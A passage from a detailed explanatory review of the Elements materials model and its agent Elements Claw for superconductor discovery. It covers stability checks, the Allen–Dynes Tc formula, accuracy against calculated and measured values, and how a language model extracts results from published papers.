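| Refractive index of crystals | 0.2936 | 0.2711 (MODNet) |
| Energy, alloys (meV per atom) | 3.7 | 8.5 (EquiformerV2) |
| Energy, FerroEle-P (meV per atom) | 2.7 | 0.6 (DPA-2) |
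| Force, Cluster-P (meV per Å) | 78.6 | 69.6 (GemNet-OC) |

Lower values are better throughout. The alloy result is the most relevant to a search among metallic rhenium compounds, and Elements has less than half the error of the next-best model there.

The exceptions to Elements' lead are larger than the preprint's text suggests. Li and colleagues write that Elements predicts forces most accurately in every category, but their table shows GemNet-OC ahead on Cluster-P. Other models predict energies more accurately than Elements on four of the fourteen datasets. The supplement calls the shortfall marginal on sets such as FerroEle-P, a collection of ferroelectric crystals, but Elements' error on that set is more than four times that of DPA-2 and the largest of the seven models.

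Even so, Elements has the lowest force error on thirteen of fourteen datasets and the lowest or joint-lowest energy error on ten. Li and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from the earlier benchmarks instead of retraining the models. The comparison therefore mixes differences in design with differences in training data, and the band-gap test suggests that the data matter a great deal.

### Newer atomic models

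The newest model in the comparison of energies and forces is DPA-2, published in 2024, and newer models have appeared since. Many developers now compete on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard that Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) introduced to test how well models pick out stable crystals before anyone runs a full DFT calculation. According to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026), Meta's models long held the top places, but EPFL's own PET-OAM-XL had taken first place by February 2026. DPA4, a descendant of DPA-2, took first place in May, as its developers announced in DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery*.

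The leading entry on Matbench Discovery is now DPA-4.1-Max, dated 31 October 2026. It has 99 million parameters, a tenth as many as Elements. About 93% of the crystals it predicts to be stable are stable according to DFT, and its mean absolute error is 0.017 eV per atom. Its training data include OMat24 and the two datasets that Li and colleagues used to fine-tune Elements-E, so the two models would be closely comparable.

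Li and colleagues report no score on this leaderboard, although they explain in their supplement that they excluded crystals in its test set from Elements-E's training data to keep such an evaluation fair. They could not have included DPA4, which came out after their preprint, but the benchmark and several strong models already existed.

Newer models can also take much less computing time to train. DeepModeling (2026) reports that each of five DPA4-series models took between 6.8 and 35.2 hours on a single processor, against 7,281.7 GPU-hours for EquiformerV3, the successor to the network behind Elements. Elements took 18,300 GPU-hours, about two and a half times as many as EquiformerV3. These comparisons are rough because the processors differ and Elements also learned molecules and denoising. But a team that wanted only the stability estimates could probably get them today with a small fraction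 of the computing time Elements took.

### Elements-G: from noise to a crystal

Elements-G is a diffusion model, the same kind of model that many image generators use. In training, a program adds more and more noise to a known crystal until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to predict the noise at every stage. To generate a crystal, the tool runs this process backwards:

1. The formula fixes which atoms go into the cell. The tool draws a random cell of roughly the right volume and scatters the atoms around its centre.
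2. The network predicts the noise in the atom positions, and the tool shifts the atoms slightly to correct it.
3. The network makes a new prediction, and the tool removes some noise from both the atoms and the cell.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the noise is gone. Any atom that has drifted outside the cell goes back in at the matching position.

Li and colleagues make the typical starting volume of the crystal's cell proportional to the number of atoms, as MatterGen did before. Many diffusion models start from random numbers centred on zero, but for a crystal this would often give a cell with almost no volume, in which the atoms would overlap and each would have an enormous number of neighbours.

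Li and colleagues measured success by the match rate, the share of test crystals whose known structure the tool reproduces from the composition alone. The rate was 66.4% on MP-20, a set of crystals with at most 20 atoms in the unit cell, compared with 64.35% for the best earlier model. On MPTS-52, which has larger cells, it was 24.95%, compared with 22.71%.

The criterion for a match is also loose, allowing the edges of the cell to differ by up to 30% and its angles by up to 10 degrees. Matched structures are usually much closer than that. On MP-20, atom positions are typically off by about 0.03 of the spacing between atoms, or just under 0.1 Å in a rhenium alloy. But even small differences in structure can come with a different Tc, as in the zirconium–palladium oxide mentioned earlier.

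The crystals in MP-20 come from the Materials Project, as do 0.2 million of the structures that Elements was trained to denoise. Li and colleagues do not report removing the test crystals from that training set. If any were in it, Elements had already been trained to restore them, which may partly explain its narrow lead in match rate over earlier models.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Elements-G for the agent on MP-20, so it has learned only from cells of up to 20 atoms. That range covers HfZrRe4, which fits in a cell of 6 or 12 atoms, but not the database compound Hf21Re25, which has 46 atoms in its formula alone.

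### Elements-E and the energy above hull

Once the agent has a structure, it uses Elements-E to check whether the compound would be stable. Elements-E predicts the formation energy, which is the compound's energy per atom minus that of the same atoms as pure elements. Li and colleagues trained the model on about 12 million DFT structures and require a predicted formation energy below zero.

A compound with a negative formation energy has lower energy than its separate elements, but it can still be unstable, because the same atoms might have even lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. Riebesell and colleagues built their benchmark partly around this difference between formation energy and stability. The usual measure of stability is the energy above hull, which the Materials Project lists for the compounds in its database.

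In an example with invented numbers, elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.40 eV per atom. The agent proposes A3B, with a predicted formation energy of −0.17 eV per atom. A3B passes the first check because its predicted formation energy is below zero.

But A3B could split into AB and pure A. Of its four atoms, two would go into AB at −0.40 each and two would become pure A at zero. The average is

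(2 × −0.40 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.20 eV per atom

A3B is at −0.17, so it could release 0.03 eV per atom by splitting, and this amount is its energy above hull. The name comes from a graph of formation energy against composition. Straight lines between the most stable compounds form the graph's lower edge, called the convex hull, and no known compound lies below it. With three elements, the lines become flat triangles, but the calculation is the same.

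Li and colleagues accept anything less than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so A3B passes the second check too. Some allowance makes sense because a material above the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does. The calculation also applies at absolute zero and leaves out the disorder that helps stabilise alloys when they form at high temperature. In HfZr3Re8, random mixing of hafnium and zirconium would lower the free energy by about 0.03 eV per atom at 2,000 K, more than half the allowance.

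The allowance is only useful if the predicted energies are accurate to within a few hundredths of an eV, and Li and colleagues give no accuracy figure for Elements-E. Other models indicate the likely range. The current leader of Matbench Discovery has an average error of 0.017 eV per atom, well within that limit. For a smaller model built on EquiformerV3, Matbench Discovery's *EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP* (2026) lists typical errors of 0.06 eV per atom for zirconium and 0.08 for vanadium. If Elements-E has errors like these, it will often misjudge whether compounds of zirconium and vanadium fall within the allowance.

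Zero may not be quite the right limit for the formation energy either. Li and colleagues fit the energies of the pure elements to their training data instead of calculating them from the elements' own crystals. Fitted values can differ from the true ones, so a compound with the same energy as its elements might not have a calculated formation energy of zero. Li and colleagues do not say whether they correct for this.

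### When a competing compound is missing

The agent can only compare a candidate with compounds that it has on file. Suppose that A and B also form A2B, with a formation energy of −0.36 eV per atom, but that the reference set does not include it. A3B could split into A2B and pure A, and the average would then be

(3 × −0.36 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.27 eV per atom

The true energy above hull is therefore 0.10 eV per atom, so A3B should fail. If A2B is missing from the reference set, the calculated value is 0.03 eV per atom and A3B passes. Adding a compound to the set can lower the hull but never raise it, so a missing compound either makes a candidate look more stable than it is or has no effect.

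The choice of reference set therefore matters. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* describes a hull built from the DFT energies of Materials Project structures, which stays the same whatever a model predicts. Li and colleagues also take the competing compounds from a database and add only the candidate's predicted energy. They call the database "our filtered comprehensive superconductor dataset" but do not describe its contents. If it holds mainly superconductors, it will lack many ordinary compounds that compete with the candidates. This is less of a concern if the phrase loosely refers to a broad collection of crystals.

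A poor structure causes the opposite error. If Elements-G proposes the wrong polymorph, its energy is likely to be too high, and the agent may reject a compound that would be stable in another form. The same can happen if the structure is right but the atoms are slightly out of place. Researchers normally let the atoms settle before calculating a crystal's energy, but Li and colleagues do not mention this step for generated crystals.

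One laboratory result supports the stability estimates. The agent rejected HfZrRe as unstable, and when the team tried to make it, the sample separated into several phases.

### Scoring the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium grid

The agent uses all of these tools together when it maps the compounds of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium. It considers every formula HfaZrbRec in which a, b and c are whole numbers that add up to 12. This gives a grid of 91 points, of which 55 contain all three elements, 33 contain two and 3 are pure elements. HfZrRe4 is the point with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 8, and HfZrRe is the point with 4 of each.

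The colour of each point shows the combined score described earlier, which is half the rescaled Tc minus a quarter of the rescaled formation energy and a quarter of the rescaled energy above hull. Rescaling sets each quantity's lowest value on the grid to 0 and its highest to 1, so scores can range from −0.5 to 0.5.

Li and colleagues do not list the values behind the map, so a worked case needs invented ones. Suppose that across the grid the predicted Tc runs from 1 to 11 K, the formation energy from −0.40 to 0.10 eV per atom, and the energy above hull from 0 to 0.25 eV per atom. Compound P has a predicted Tc of 9 K, a formation energy of −0.30 and an energy above hull of 0.02. The rescaled values are:

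- Tc: (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.80
- formation energy: (−0.30 + 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20
- energy above hull: 0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08

The score is 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.33.

Compound Q has a higher predicted Tc of 11 K, but its formation energy is −0.25 and its energy above hull is 0.10, twice the limit. Its rescaled values are 1.00, 0.30 and 0.40, so it scores 0.50 − 0.075 − 0.10 = 0.325. The two compounds would look almost identical on the map, although only P passes the stability check.

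A third compound can even change the ranking of P and Q. If one very unstable formula doubled the range of the energy above hull from 0.25 to 0.50, the rescaled values for P and Q would fall by half. P would then score 0.34 and Q 0.375, so Q would rank above P.

The formation energy is also odd to include in the score. It measures how much lower in energy a compound is than its pure elements, and some combinations of elements bind more strongly than others whether or not a particular compound is stable. The energy above hull already uses the formation energy to make the comparison that matters for stability. These quirks matter less because the agent filtered and ranked its candidates separately. The score mainly shows where the promising compounds lie on the map and is not a ranking of what to make first.

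## Calculated critical temperatures and the missing theory

Predicted Tc makes up half of the score on the agent's map, but no theory gives the Tc of every superconductor. Li and colleagues therefore trained Elements-T, the tool that predicts Tc, on quantum calculations, which hold for conventional superconductors. Elements-T learns to reproduce calculated rather than measured values, so a prediction can be wrong because it misses the calculated value or because that value is itself wrong. The agent then compares its predictions with published experiments, and the team makes a few of the compounds.

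### The Allen–Dynes formula

Most calculations of a conventional superconductor's Tc end with a formula that the physicists Philip Allen and Robert Dynes published in 1975, building on earlier work by William McMillan:

Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

Here "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The formula has three inputs:

- λ is the strength of the electron–phonon coupling, a pure number.
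- ω_log is an average frequency of those vibrations, converted into a temperature. A value of 200 K corresponds to about four trillion vibrations a second.
- μ*, the Coulomb pseudopotential, is a pure number for the repulsion between electrons that remains after allowing for the delay in the lattice's response.

Both λ and ω_log come from a single curve, the Eliashberg spectral function α²F(ω), which gives the strength of the coupling at each vibration frequency ω. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), a paper on neural networks for materials, sets out the definitions:

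λ = 2 ∫ α²F(ω) / ω dω

ω_log = exp[ (2/λ) ∫ ln(ω) × α²F(ω) / ω dω ]

Dividing by ω gives slow vibrations extra weight in λ. The second formula is a logarithmic average. If half of λ comes from vibrations at 100 K and half from vibrations at 400 K, ω_log is √(100 × 400) = 200 K, compared with an ordinary average of 250 K. A crystal with soft, slow vibrations therefore tends to have a large λ, which raises Tc, but a small ω_log, which lowers it.

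Take a compound with ω_log = 200 K, λ = 0.8 and μ* = 0.1:

- top of the fraction: 1.04 × 1.8 = 1.872
- bottom of the fraction: 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.496 = 0.650
- exponent: −1.872 ÷ 0.650 = −2.88
- Tc: (200 ÷ 1.2) × 0.0562 = 9.4 K

Small errors in λ matter a great deal. When Elements-T predicts λ, it is off by 0.08 on average. An error of that size moves the example to 7.4 K or 11.3 K, so getting λ wrong by 10% gets Tc wrong by about 20%. Weakly coupled materials fare worse:

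| True λ | Tc if λ is 0.08 too low | Correct Tc | Tc if λ is 0.08 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 K | 9.4 K | 11.3 K |
| 0.4 | 0.2 K | 0.8 K | 2.1 K |

The agent's 4 K cut-off lies between these two cases and corresponds to a λ of about 0.58 for the same vibrations. Errors in ω_log affect Tc less because Tc is proportional to ω_log. The average error in ω_log is about 24 K, which would shift the Tc of the 9.4 K example by 1.1 K.

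Physicists usually choose a value for μ* rather than calculate it. *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses 0.1, which it describes as typical for theoretical Tc values, and Li and colleagues also use 0.1. Choosing 0.13 instead would lower the example's Tc from 9.4 K to 7.6 K, almost as large a change as the average error in λ causes.

Even so, the formula is much more accurate than its predecessor. The simplest BCS formula, 1.13 × frequency × exp(−1/λ), would give about 65 K for a compound with λ = 0.8 and vibrations at 200 K. *Sparse Statistical Modeling in Condensed Matter Physics* (2026) compared such formulas with measurements on superconducting elements and found that the BCS formula typically gives a Tc at least ten times too high. It also found that λ was the most important of the tested properties for predicting an element's Tc.

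### Where a calculated Tc comes from

*Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks* lists the steps behind a calculated Tc. A program first moves the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish. It then calculates how the crystal vibrates and how strongly each vibration scatters electrons, sampling both on a grid of points. It combines the results into the spectral function, calculates λ and ω_log from that function, and puts them into the Allen–Dynes formula. Researchers choose how fine the grids are and how much to smooth the result, so two groups can get different Tc values for the same crystal.

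Li and colleagues say standard calculations for Zr2VRe3 take about two days. At that rate, one computer would need more than ten thousand years to process 2.4 million crystals. Elements-T avoids this by learning from several thousand calculations that other groups already ran.

### What Elements-T learned from

Li and colleagues considered training on SuperCon's measurements but found duplicates, labelling errors and missing crystal structures. Calculated data always come with a structure, because each calculation starts from a known position for every atom. Calculations can also give a Tc near zero, whereas SuperCon3D, which pairs measurements with structures, leaves out materials that do not superconduct.

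The training data come from three collections:

| Collection | Structures | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated Tc, from JARVIS | 1,227 | Tc |
| Electron–phonon calculations | 8,241 | λ and ω_log |
| Electronic properties, from JARVIS | Not stated | Band gap, electrical and thermal conductivity, Seebeck coefficient |

JARVIS is a public database of calculated material properties. The 8,241 structures come from a large computer search for conventional superconductors. The Seebeck coefficient is the voltage a material develops per degree of temperature difference across it.

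The preprint gives two accounts of the second collection. According to its methods section, only the 1,227 JARVIS structures have a Tc label. The supplement describes a single Tc dataset drawn from both sources, which implies that the 8,241 structures from the other source have one too. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for validation, which leaves about 245 crystals for testing Tc predictions under the first account and about 1,900 under the second.

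Elements-T is trained to predict ten quantities together: Tc, λ, ω_log, the band gap, and two values each for the Seebeck coefficient, electrical conductivity and thermal conductivity. Each pair has one value for materials that conduct through electrons and one for materials that conduct through missing electrons. The quantities other than Tc are included to help predict Tc. A material with a wide band gap is an insulator and very unlikely to superconduct, and λ and ω_log are inputs to the formula for Tc.

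Few structures come with all ten values. Li and colleagues fill in the missing values with zeros and then mask them, excluding them from the training error. Without the mask, a structure with no recorded band gap would count as having a band gap of zero, and the model would learn that it is a metal. The training error weights Tc by 20, λ and the band gap by 5 each, and everything else by 1.

### Below 1 K, against other calculations

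Li and colleagues trained three versions of the model, two of them without the initial training on 125 million structures. They compared two routes to Tc: predicting it directly, or predicting λ and ω_log and putting these into the formula. The table gives mean absolute errors against the calculated values:

| Version | λ | ω_log (K) | Tc, direct (K) | Tc, through the formula (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
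| 28 million parameters, no pretraining | 0.13 | 29.82 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 1 billion parameters, no pretraining | 0.11 | 26.17 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 1 billion parameters, pretrained | 0.08 | 23.76 | 0.98 | 1.16 |

The larger network cuts the direct error by 21%, and pretraining by a further 22%. Size and pretraining therefore help about equally for Tc, whereas pretraining matters far more for band gaps. Li and colleagues did not test a small pretrained model, which might do nearly as well as the large one and would run faster.

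The main text gives 0.992 K for what appears to be the same 0.98 K result, along with an R² of 0.816. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

Direct prediction does better in every version, partly because training gives Tc four times the weight of λ and twenty times that of ω_log. The formula also magnifies errors in λ, as in the worked example. But the indirect route lets a researcher see why a prediction is high. A Tc of 12 K calls for different checks depending on whether it comes from strong coupling or fast vibrations. A large gap between the two routes' predictions would also be an easy way to spot compounds for which the model may be unreliable, though Li and colleagues don't describe using it that way.

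The figure of 0.98 K probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues split the data at random, and databases of calculated crystals contain many close relatives, such as the same structure with zirconium in place of hafnium. When one relative is in the training set and the other is in the validation set, Tc is easier to predict than it would be for an unfamiliar type of compound. The ablation also compares Elements only with other versions of itself. Li and colleagues write in their discussion that Elements sets a new benchmark for Tc prediction, but they report no score from anyone else's model on calculated Tc.

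Accuracy also varies with symmetry. Elements-T does best on cubic crystals and somewhat worse on the least symmetric ones. Li and colleagues suggest that symmetry makes the mapping from structure to property easier to learn. Another possible explanation is that the training data contains more simple cubic crystals, because they take the least computation.

### About a factor of two, against measurements

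The error below 1 K is measured against calculated Tc, so it doesn't show that the model can tell a real 5 K superconductor from a real 8 K one. A model could match every calculation exactly and still be wrong about a real sample.

Li and colleagues also report a test against measured Tc, using the ordered crystals in SuperCon3D. The mean absolute error is 0.703 on a logarithmic scale, and R² falls to 0.548. A logarithmic scale suits these data because predicting 2 K for a 1 K material counts as the same error as predicting 200 K for a 100 K one.

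Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues, who built SuperCon3D, state the base of the logarithm. An error of 0.703 means a factor of about five if the logarithm is base 10, or about two if it is natural.

The published scores point to natural logarithms. R² compares a model's squared errors with the spread of the true values, so an error and an R² together imply a minimum spread. One model that Chen and colleagues tested has an error of 0.578 and an R² of 0.827. The standard deviation of the data must then be at least

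0.578 ÷ √(1 − 0.827) = 1.39

In base 10, that is a factor of about 25 in either direction. If the middle of the data were 10 K, a Tc of 0.4 K or 250 K would be unremarkable, but 250 K is about the highest Tc ever measured. In natural logarithms the factor is 4, which gives a range of 2.5 K to 40 K and fits known superconductors much better. The typical error is therefore almost certainly a factor of two. For a material with a Tc of 6 K, the model would typically predict about 3 K or 12 K.

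Li and colleagues ran this test on a separate version of Elements, which they trained on measured Tc, with λ, ω_log and calculated Tc as extra targets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other nine. Elements-T, the version that screens crystals for the agent, was not tested this way and has never been trained on measured Tc.

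Adding calculated Tc as a target reduced the error from 0.732 to 0.703. Li and colleagues call this a significant boost, but the error varies by much more than that across the ten parts, with a standard deviation of 0.109 without the extra target and 0.075 with it.

They also write that Elements beats all competing baselines, meaning seven earlier neural networks. Chen and colleagues had already published better scores on the same kind of test:

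| Model | Error (log scale) | As a factor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, composition and structure | 0.578 | 1.8 | 0.827 |
| SODNet | 0.622 | 1.9 | 0.595 |
| Support vector machine, composition only | 0.632 | 1.9 | 0.801 |
| Elements, with calculated Tc | 0.703 | 2.0 | 0.548 |
| Elements | 0.732 | 2.1 | 0.505 |
| ALIGNN | 0.755 | 2.1 | 0.479 |

SODNet is the neural network Chen and colleagues designed for SuperCon3D. A support vector machine is a much older and simpler method that works from a list of properties people chose in advance. Li and colleagues leave both methods out of their comparison, although Wenbing Huang and Rui Jiao are authors of both papers. Five of the seven baseline results in the preprint match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, so the tests are probably close enough to compare. The exact ranking is uncertain because the errors vary between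 parts of the data. Still, Li and colleagues' model was not the best predictor of measured Tc, despite having a billion parameters and using 18,300 hours of processor time.

The contents of SuperCon3D may explain why simple methods do so well. According to *Supplementary Materials for Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (2024), the dataset's most frequent elements are oxygen, copper, lanthanum, barium and yttrium, which are the main ingredients of many cuprates. A model can tell a cuprate from a metal alloy by its formula alone, and cuprates usually have a much higher Tc. Much of a model's score may therefore come from recognising the family. The agent searched for the best compounds within one family, rhenium-rich metals, and the SuperCon3D score is weak evidence of how well Elements can do that.

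### The screening model and 66 known superconductors

The best evidence of Elements-T's own accuracy is a list of 66 superconductors that the agent found in published papers but that SuperCon3D lacks. Li and colleagues give a predicted and a measured Tc for each. The two differ by 5.2 K on average, more than five times Elements-T's error against calculated values. Fifty of the 66 predictions are too high. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error is again a factor of about two.

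| Compound | Predicted Tc (K) | Measured Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|
| NbN | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| MoN (one of three forms listed) | 33.8 | 5 |
| SrC6 | 21.3 | 1.6 |
| Nb3Al | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| BaH12 | 6.6 | 20 |

Some of the overestimates arise because only materials with a predicted Tc above 4 K could be listed. A superconductor with a Tc of 3 K appears in the list if the model overestimates its Tc by 2 K, but is left out if the model underestimates it by 2 K. Across all superconductors, the average error could be smaller or larger than 5.2 K, and the bias towards high predictions is probably weaker than in the list.

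But the same effect applies to any search that picks the highest predictions. A compound ranks near the top partly because of its real properties and partly because the model happened to overestimate it. The agent's users can therefore expect their chosen compounds to fall short of predictions, as Hf21Re25 did.

Elements-T can still be useful for ranking materials, which is mostly how Li and colleagues use it. In their comparison with published experiments, precision is 15.9% among the lowest predictions and 72.4% among those above 15 K. A chemist who tests the highest-ranked materials should find more superconductors than one who tests at random, even if most of the predicted temperatures are wrong.

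### Other recent predictors

*Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* is one of the few machine-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 that give a model's error against measured Tc. The training data for the model, DAO-P, include 1,017 ordered superconductors with known structures and 748 with known formulas but structures generated by a companion model, DAO-G. Adding the 748 reduces the error from 0.761 to 0.714 on the logarithmic scale, and the error falls in all five rounds of cross-validation. The result is close to the 0.703 for Elements, though the two teams divided their data differently. Li and colleagues could try adding structures generated by Elements-G to their own training data.

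Disordered crystals are another source of data that Elements doesn't use. SODNet's error on ordered crystals fell from 0.622 to 0.584 when Chen and colleagues added disordered ones to its training set. If a site holds magnesium in 90% of cells and aluminium in the rest, models such as SODNet describe it with a weighted average of the numbers that represent the two elements. *Improving Disordered Crystal Modeling with Nonlinear Atomic Embedding for Superconducting Materials* adds a learned correction to this average, because the effects of two elements sharing a site don't simply add up. It reports lower errors than the baseline models on SuperCon3D and on part of the larger 3DSC dataset.

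A model can also be tested on materials discovered after its training data end, which is less likely to overstate its accuracy than cross-validation. Chen and colleagues tested SODNet this way on seven superconductors. For six of them, its predictions were within 21% of the measured Tc, including 2.82 K for a zirconium–palladium oxide that superconducts at 2.73 K. For the seventh, titanium under extreme pressure, it predicted 8.5 K instead of 26 K. Seven materials are too few for a reliable average, and some had close relatives among known superconductors, but the test resembles the task of searching for new ones.

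*Electron-affinity difference distributions as an organizing principle for superconductivity* (2025) reports the discovery of a new superconductor, PtPb3Bi. Its dataset matches measured superconductors with crystal structures, and includes a material only if the structures recorded for it are similar enough. This helps avoid pairing the Tc of one polymorph with the structure of another.

Other recent work relies on calculated critical temperatures. *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks* obtains its Tc values from quantum calculations. *ALIGNN 2.0* predicts Tc directly to find candidates, then refines some of the values using the spectral function and the Allen–Dynes formula. Li and colleagues found direct prediction more accurate, but their comparison used λ and ω_log from their own model. A better estimate of the whole spectral function could reverse the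 result.

### Cuprates, iron-based materials and magnetism

Standard DFT handles cuprates and iron-based superconductors poorly, and Li and colleagues concede that this limits Elements-T too. They propose adding data from more accurate but much slower methods.

More accurate methods would solve only part of the problem, because the Allen–Dynes formula would still calculate a cuprate's critical temperature as if vibrations paired its electrons. Training the model on more of these values would improve its predictions of the formula's results, but not of the cuprate's actual critical temperature.

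*Two-Channel Allen-Dynes Framework for Superconducting Critical Temperatures* (2026) tries to extend the formula by adding a second coupling for pairing through magnetic fluctuations. It works well for 19 materials whose inputs were all measured independently of Tc, with an R² of 0.961 on a logarithmic scale. For 12 unconventional superconductors (cuprates, nickelates and iron-based materials), the paper adjusts the second coupling until the formula gives the known Tc, so it calls these results consistency checks rather than predictions. Researchers can't use this method to find new unconventional superconductors because they would need to know the Tc first.

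Magnetism can also disrupt conventional superconductivity. The two electrons in a conventional Cooper pair have opposite spins, so they act like tiny magnets pointing in opposite directions. A magnetic atom affects the two differently and can break the pair. The Allen–Dynes formula has no term for this, and none of the ten quantities Elements-T learns is magnetic. A compound with strong coupling can therefore get a high predicted Tc even if magnetism would prevent it from superconducting. Li and colleagues blame magnetic vanadium atoms for the failure of Zr2VRe3.

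Whether vanadium is magnetic depends on the crystal around it, so someone has to calculate or measure the magnetism of each compound. Banning vanadium would not fix the problem, because the list of 66 known superconductors includes five vanadium compounds, three of which have a higher measured Tc than Elements-T predicted. Adding a calculated magnetic moment to the training targets would be an easy first step.

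### Which errors experiments can correct

Published experiments correct Elements-T's false alarms much better than they correct its missed superconductors. The classifier learns from the false alarms, but the agent looked for papers only on materials with a predicted Tc above 4 K. If Elements-T predicts a Tc of 2 K for a real superconductor, the agent never looks it up, so the classifier never learns from the error.

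Unconventional superconductors are especially likely to be missed this way, because the calculation leaves out whatever pairs their electrons, but some get through. The 66 include two chromium arsenides, K2Cr3As3 and Rb2Cr3As3, which physicists suspect are unconventional. Elements-T predicted critical temperatures of 5.5 K for the first and 6.8 K for the second, and the measured values are 6.1 K and 4.8 K. These predictions are good, but that may be luck, and they don't show that vibrations pair the electrons.

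Tran and colleagues estimate that most known superconductors are unconventional, so the 4 K cut-off could have removed many superconductors. Li and colleagues do not report how many known superconductors were among the roughly 70,000 materials it removed. The agent could estimate the number by reading the papers on a random sample of those materials.

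## Published experiments and how the agent reads them

The easiest way to check a predicted superconductor is to find out whether someone has already tested it. Elements Claw does this in the first stage of its search by using a language model to read published papers. The model's conclusions are later used to train the classifier, so a misread paper can affect what the agent recommends.

### From 72,000 crystals to 1,524

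The 4 K cut-off on predicted Tc leaves 1,524 of the roughly 72,000 crystals from MPDS and the kagome database, about 2%, which makes the reading manageable. With five papers per crystal and three readings of each paper, the agent would do about 23,000 readings for the 1,524 crystals, compared with more than a million for all 72,000.

The agent then retrieves the original papers on each crystal. Li and colleagues do not describe how it searches or how many papers it finds. This matters because the paper that first describes a crystal often covers only its structure, and another group may measure its superconductivity years later. The agent does find some evidence of these later measurements, including a line in a textbook table for V3Pb, a compound of vanadium and lead.

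### One paper at a time

GPT-5.4 receives one paper at a time, with a file listing the edges of the crystal's unit cell and the position of every atom in it. The file's formula counts all the atoms in the cell, so Nb3Sn may appear as Nb6Sn2. The model must first reduce the formula to its simplest form, which papers normally use.

The agent then determines whether an experiment showed that the material superconducts, and at what temperature. It also determines whether the crystal in the paper has the same structure as the one in the file, and how the researchers made the material, including the temperature and pressure they used.

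Li and colleagues instruct the model to avoid several mistakes in its first answer. Papers on superconductors often quote the Tc of a famous material for comparison, such as 39 K for magnesium diboride. That number doesn't count, and neither does the temperature at which a material becomes magnetic. A paper may also name an instrument that laboratories use to study both superconductors and ordinary magnets, so the name alone doesn't show that a material is a superconductor.

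For the second answer, the model has to use the positions of the atoms, because two crystals can have the same symmetry and similar cells but different arrangements of atoms. The prompt gives manganese phosphide (MnP) and iron boride (FeB) as an example.

### Combining the papers

A second prompt gives the model its answers for all the papers on a crystal and asks for one verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning |
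|---|---|
| y | An experiment found superconductivity in this crystal structure |
| n | An experiment looked for superconductivity and did not find it |
| n(common sense) | The material is a typical insulator, whether or not anyone has tested it |
| have not been proved | The papers do not settle the question |

Under the strictest rule, the model must not answer "y" if the superconductor in a paper has a different structure type or cell dimensions that differ by more than 5%, even if the formula is identical. A theoretical prediction of superconductivity doesn't count as proof either.

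Another rule separates "not tested" from "not superconducting". A chemist who publishes a new crystal structure usually has no reason to cool the sample to 2 K. If the agent labeled all these crystals non-superconductors, it would train the classifier to reject the materials the search is meant to find.

The model returns seven items: the verdict, the Tc, whether the material is easy to make, whether it contains toxic elements, whether its structure comes from MPDS, whether the formulas match, and a short note on the structure.

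This list omits pressure, although a material may superconduct only when squeezed. Other teams record it. *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a toolkit for collecting data from materials papers, uses a prompt to extract the conditions alongside each Tc. *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) keeps several Tc values for one composition when researchers measured it at different pressures or doping levels.

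The seven items also leave out the lowest temperature tested, which SuperCon records for negative results. A material cooled only to 4.2 K therefore gets the same "n" as one cooled to 0.05 K.

### Non-superconductors without a test

The "common sense" verdict covers materials that chemists expect to be insulators. It relies on oxidation states, which are the charges atoms would have if the electrons in each bond belonged entirely to one atom. Aluminium normally has a charge of +3 and oxygen −2, so the charges in Al2O3 cancel and no electrons are left over to carry a current.

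The prompt has four such rules, which cover oxides of a single element in its most stable state, such as Al2O3 and TiO2; fluorides such as Na3AlF6; salts such as phosphates, sulphates and carbonates; and any compound of three or more elements in which every element is in its most stable state and the charges balance. The rules do not apply to groups of materials that include many superconductors, such as alloys, metal nitrides and borides, layered compounds of sulphur or selenium, and oxides that contain copper.

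These rules are reasonable for pure crystals but can mislead about doped ones. In strontium titanate, SrTiO3, the charges of +2, +4 and three times −2 add up to zero, so it counts as a non-superconductor under the last rule. But physicists have known since the 1960s that it superconducts below about half a kelvin once doping supplies free electrons.

Li and colleagues do not report how many of their non-superconductors got the label this way. They call the whole group "verified", which implies that someone tested each one. If many are obvious insulators, they are also easy training examples that do little to help the classifier tell one metal from another.

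### Furnaces, pressure and toxic elements

The model also judges whether an ordinary laboratory could make the material. It answers yes if researchers made it at normal pressure and within one of these limits:

| Method | Highest temperature |
|---|---|
| Long heating in open air | 1,600 °C |
| Heating in flowing oxygen | 1,150 °C |
| Heating in a sealed quartz tube | 1,200 °C |
| Arc melting, which melts metals with an electric arc | 3,000 °C |
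| Reaction in hot water under pressure | 210 °C |

The prompt tells the agent to answer "no" for a material that needs more than 5 gigapascals, about 50,000 times atmospheric pressure. It has no rule for a synthesis at 3 gigapascals, which is above normal pressure but below the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assuming normal pressure keeps the agent from exploring high-pressure hydrides.

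Only beryllium, mercury and thallium count as toxic, although chemists would also handle arsenic, cadmium and lead with care. The choice also has a scientific drawback, because some of the cuprates with the highest known Tc contain mercury or thallium.

None of these answers changes whether a compound is classed as a superconductor. BeNb3, for example, counts as a known superconductor even though it contains beryllium. The agent considers the practical limits later, when it picks compounds to make.

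### Molybdenum nitride from start to finish

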